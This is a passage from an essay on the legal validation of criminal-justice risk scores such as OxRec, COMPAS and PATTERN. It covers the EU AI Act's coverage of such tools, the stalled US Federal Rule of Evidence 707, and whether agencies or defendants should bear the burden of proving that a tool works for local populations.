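They are less persuaded by the distinction between OxRec and the other three tools. Those tools also grew out of statistical research, and the exception for rules written by people seems intended for simple software, such as a program that sorts a customer list. But staff can fill in some statistical tools on paper, and the Act would not cover a paper form because it is not a machine-based system.

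A broad reading of the Act could cover ordinary statistics in schools, banks and hospitals, while a narrow one could leave out scores that affect a person's freedom. Neither reading depends on how likely a tool is to fail on new people. Under the inspectors' reading, the Act would require more evidence for OxRec than for STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007, even though researchers had tested OxRec on a large Dutch sample and the other two had no Dutch validation. A law meant to address distribution shift would do better to base its requirements on how an agency uses a score than on the kind of mathematics that produced it.

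### The stalled American rule

In the United States, proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would put the burden on the party that offers a machine's output as evidence. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* reproduces the version published in August 2025. The rule would apply when a party offers machine-generated evidence without an expert witness, if a witness giving the same evidence would have to meet the standard for experts. It would exempt simple scientific instruments.

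In *New Evidence Rule 707 Would Set Standards for AI-Generated Courtroom Evidence*, Stone lists what the party would have to show: that the output rests on sufficient facts or data, that reliable principles and methods produced it, and that it reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts. The last requirement matters most for distribution shift. A model that predicts reoffending well in Florida might fail this requirement in a Kentucky case if different facts predict reoffending there. In its draft note, the committee told courts to consider whether the training data represent the population involved in the case.

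The rule is not in force. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026) lists two hearings and more than 70 written comments on it. According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee revised the text in May 2026 but recommended no action for the time being, and the committee above it agreed in June. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that another meeting on the draft was due in autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

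Critics of the proposed rule disagree about what is wrong with it. The American Bar Association considers it redundant, while the American Association for Justice, a group of trial lawyers, finds it too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) warns that the rule could encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. For example, parties might take the rule as permission to leave out the expert, and the other side could not then question that expert about the training data.

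Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor, thinks existing rules already handle most AI evidence, because an expert who relies on a tool must show that it is reliable. The remaining gap, according to his summary reproduced in Solum (2026), *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*, concerns witnesses who are not experts. For example, no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

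Even if Rule 707 took effect, it would do little about the risk scores that judges see most often, because the federal rules of evidence mostly do not apply to bail or sentencing hearings. In Wisconsin, Loomis argued that COMPAS would fail the test for expert evidence at a trial, but the court did not have to decide because the state's rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing either. A tool could therefore face a stricter test in a dispute over money than at a sentencing hearing.

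### Proof before use or challenge afterwards

The burden of proof matters most when data are scarce. Suppose a tool estimates a 40% risk of reoffending for each of 100 people from a small group, but the true rate for people like them is 30%. A defendant who had to prove that the tool overstated the group's risk, at the usual 5% significance level, would fail more than a third of the time. If the tool's estimate were exactly right instead, an agency that had to prove, at the same level, that the tool did not overstate the risk by ten points or more would also fail more than a third of the time. Whoever has the burden would therefore often lose a case they should win, whereas with 1,000 records either side would almost always succeed.

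The agency is better able to test the tool than a defendant is, which is a strong reason to make the agency show that it works. The agency can collect more records, pool them with those of other agencies and inspect the software. A defendant usually has only their own file. One study by the agency can also serve everyone the tool scores, while individual challenges would repeat the same work.

Challenges after the fact are slow too. Ewert's took 18 years from first complaint to final ruling, and a pretrial defendant's case would be over long before a court decided whether the score was valid. Some errors, such as OxRec's swapped formulas, are also invisible to the people they affect.

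Supporters of existing tools can reply that nobody asks judges to prove that their intuition works equally well for Métis and white defendants. Suspending a tool until somebody has tested it on every group could leave decisions to that untested intuition. This is a good argument against demanding perfection, but a weaker one for leaving a tool untested, because the claim that the tool beats human judgement for a particular group also needs evidence. The agency could be required to show that its tool does better for that group than the procedure it would replace.

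An agency can largely test a risk score before using it, because researchers can calculate scores from old records, as DeMichele and colleagues did with the PSA. Such a study can show whether the scores rank people well and match local outcomes, but not how judges will react to them.

Small groups are the hardest case because a tribe or language minority may never supply 1,000 records, and a strict rule could deny its members a tool that would have helped some of them win release. The Canadian standard is more flexible because it requires all reasonable steps, not all possible ones. An agency that still had too few records after pooling them could use the scores to offer help but not to justify detaining anyone. That would put most of the burden of uncertainty on the agency, as Singh and Castillo propose for prisoners.

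People scored by a tool would still need a right to challenge it, since an agency can test the wrong group or overlook a change in the law. Under a workable division drawn from Ewert, the person shows a credible reason to doubt the tool, and the agency then has to show what it did about that doubt. The reason could be a new statute, a difference between the local population and the training population, or a study from elsewhere that found a gap. To show this, defendants need access to the facts the tool uses and their weights, the dates and places of its training data, and its results by group.

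Evidence that a tool works also goes out of date. A study of people released in 2019 is weak evidence of how well a tool works in a court whose bail law changed in 2025, so permission to use a tool could expire on a fixed date or when the relevant law changes. It should also be clear what happens if a tool fails. Federal prisons kept using PATTERN after repeated reviews found that it overstated Black women's risk relative to white women's.
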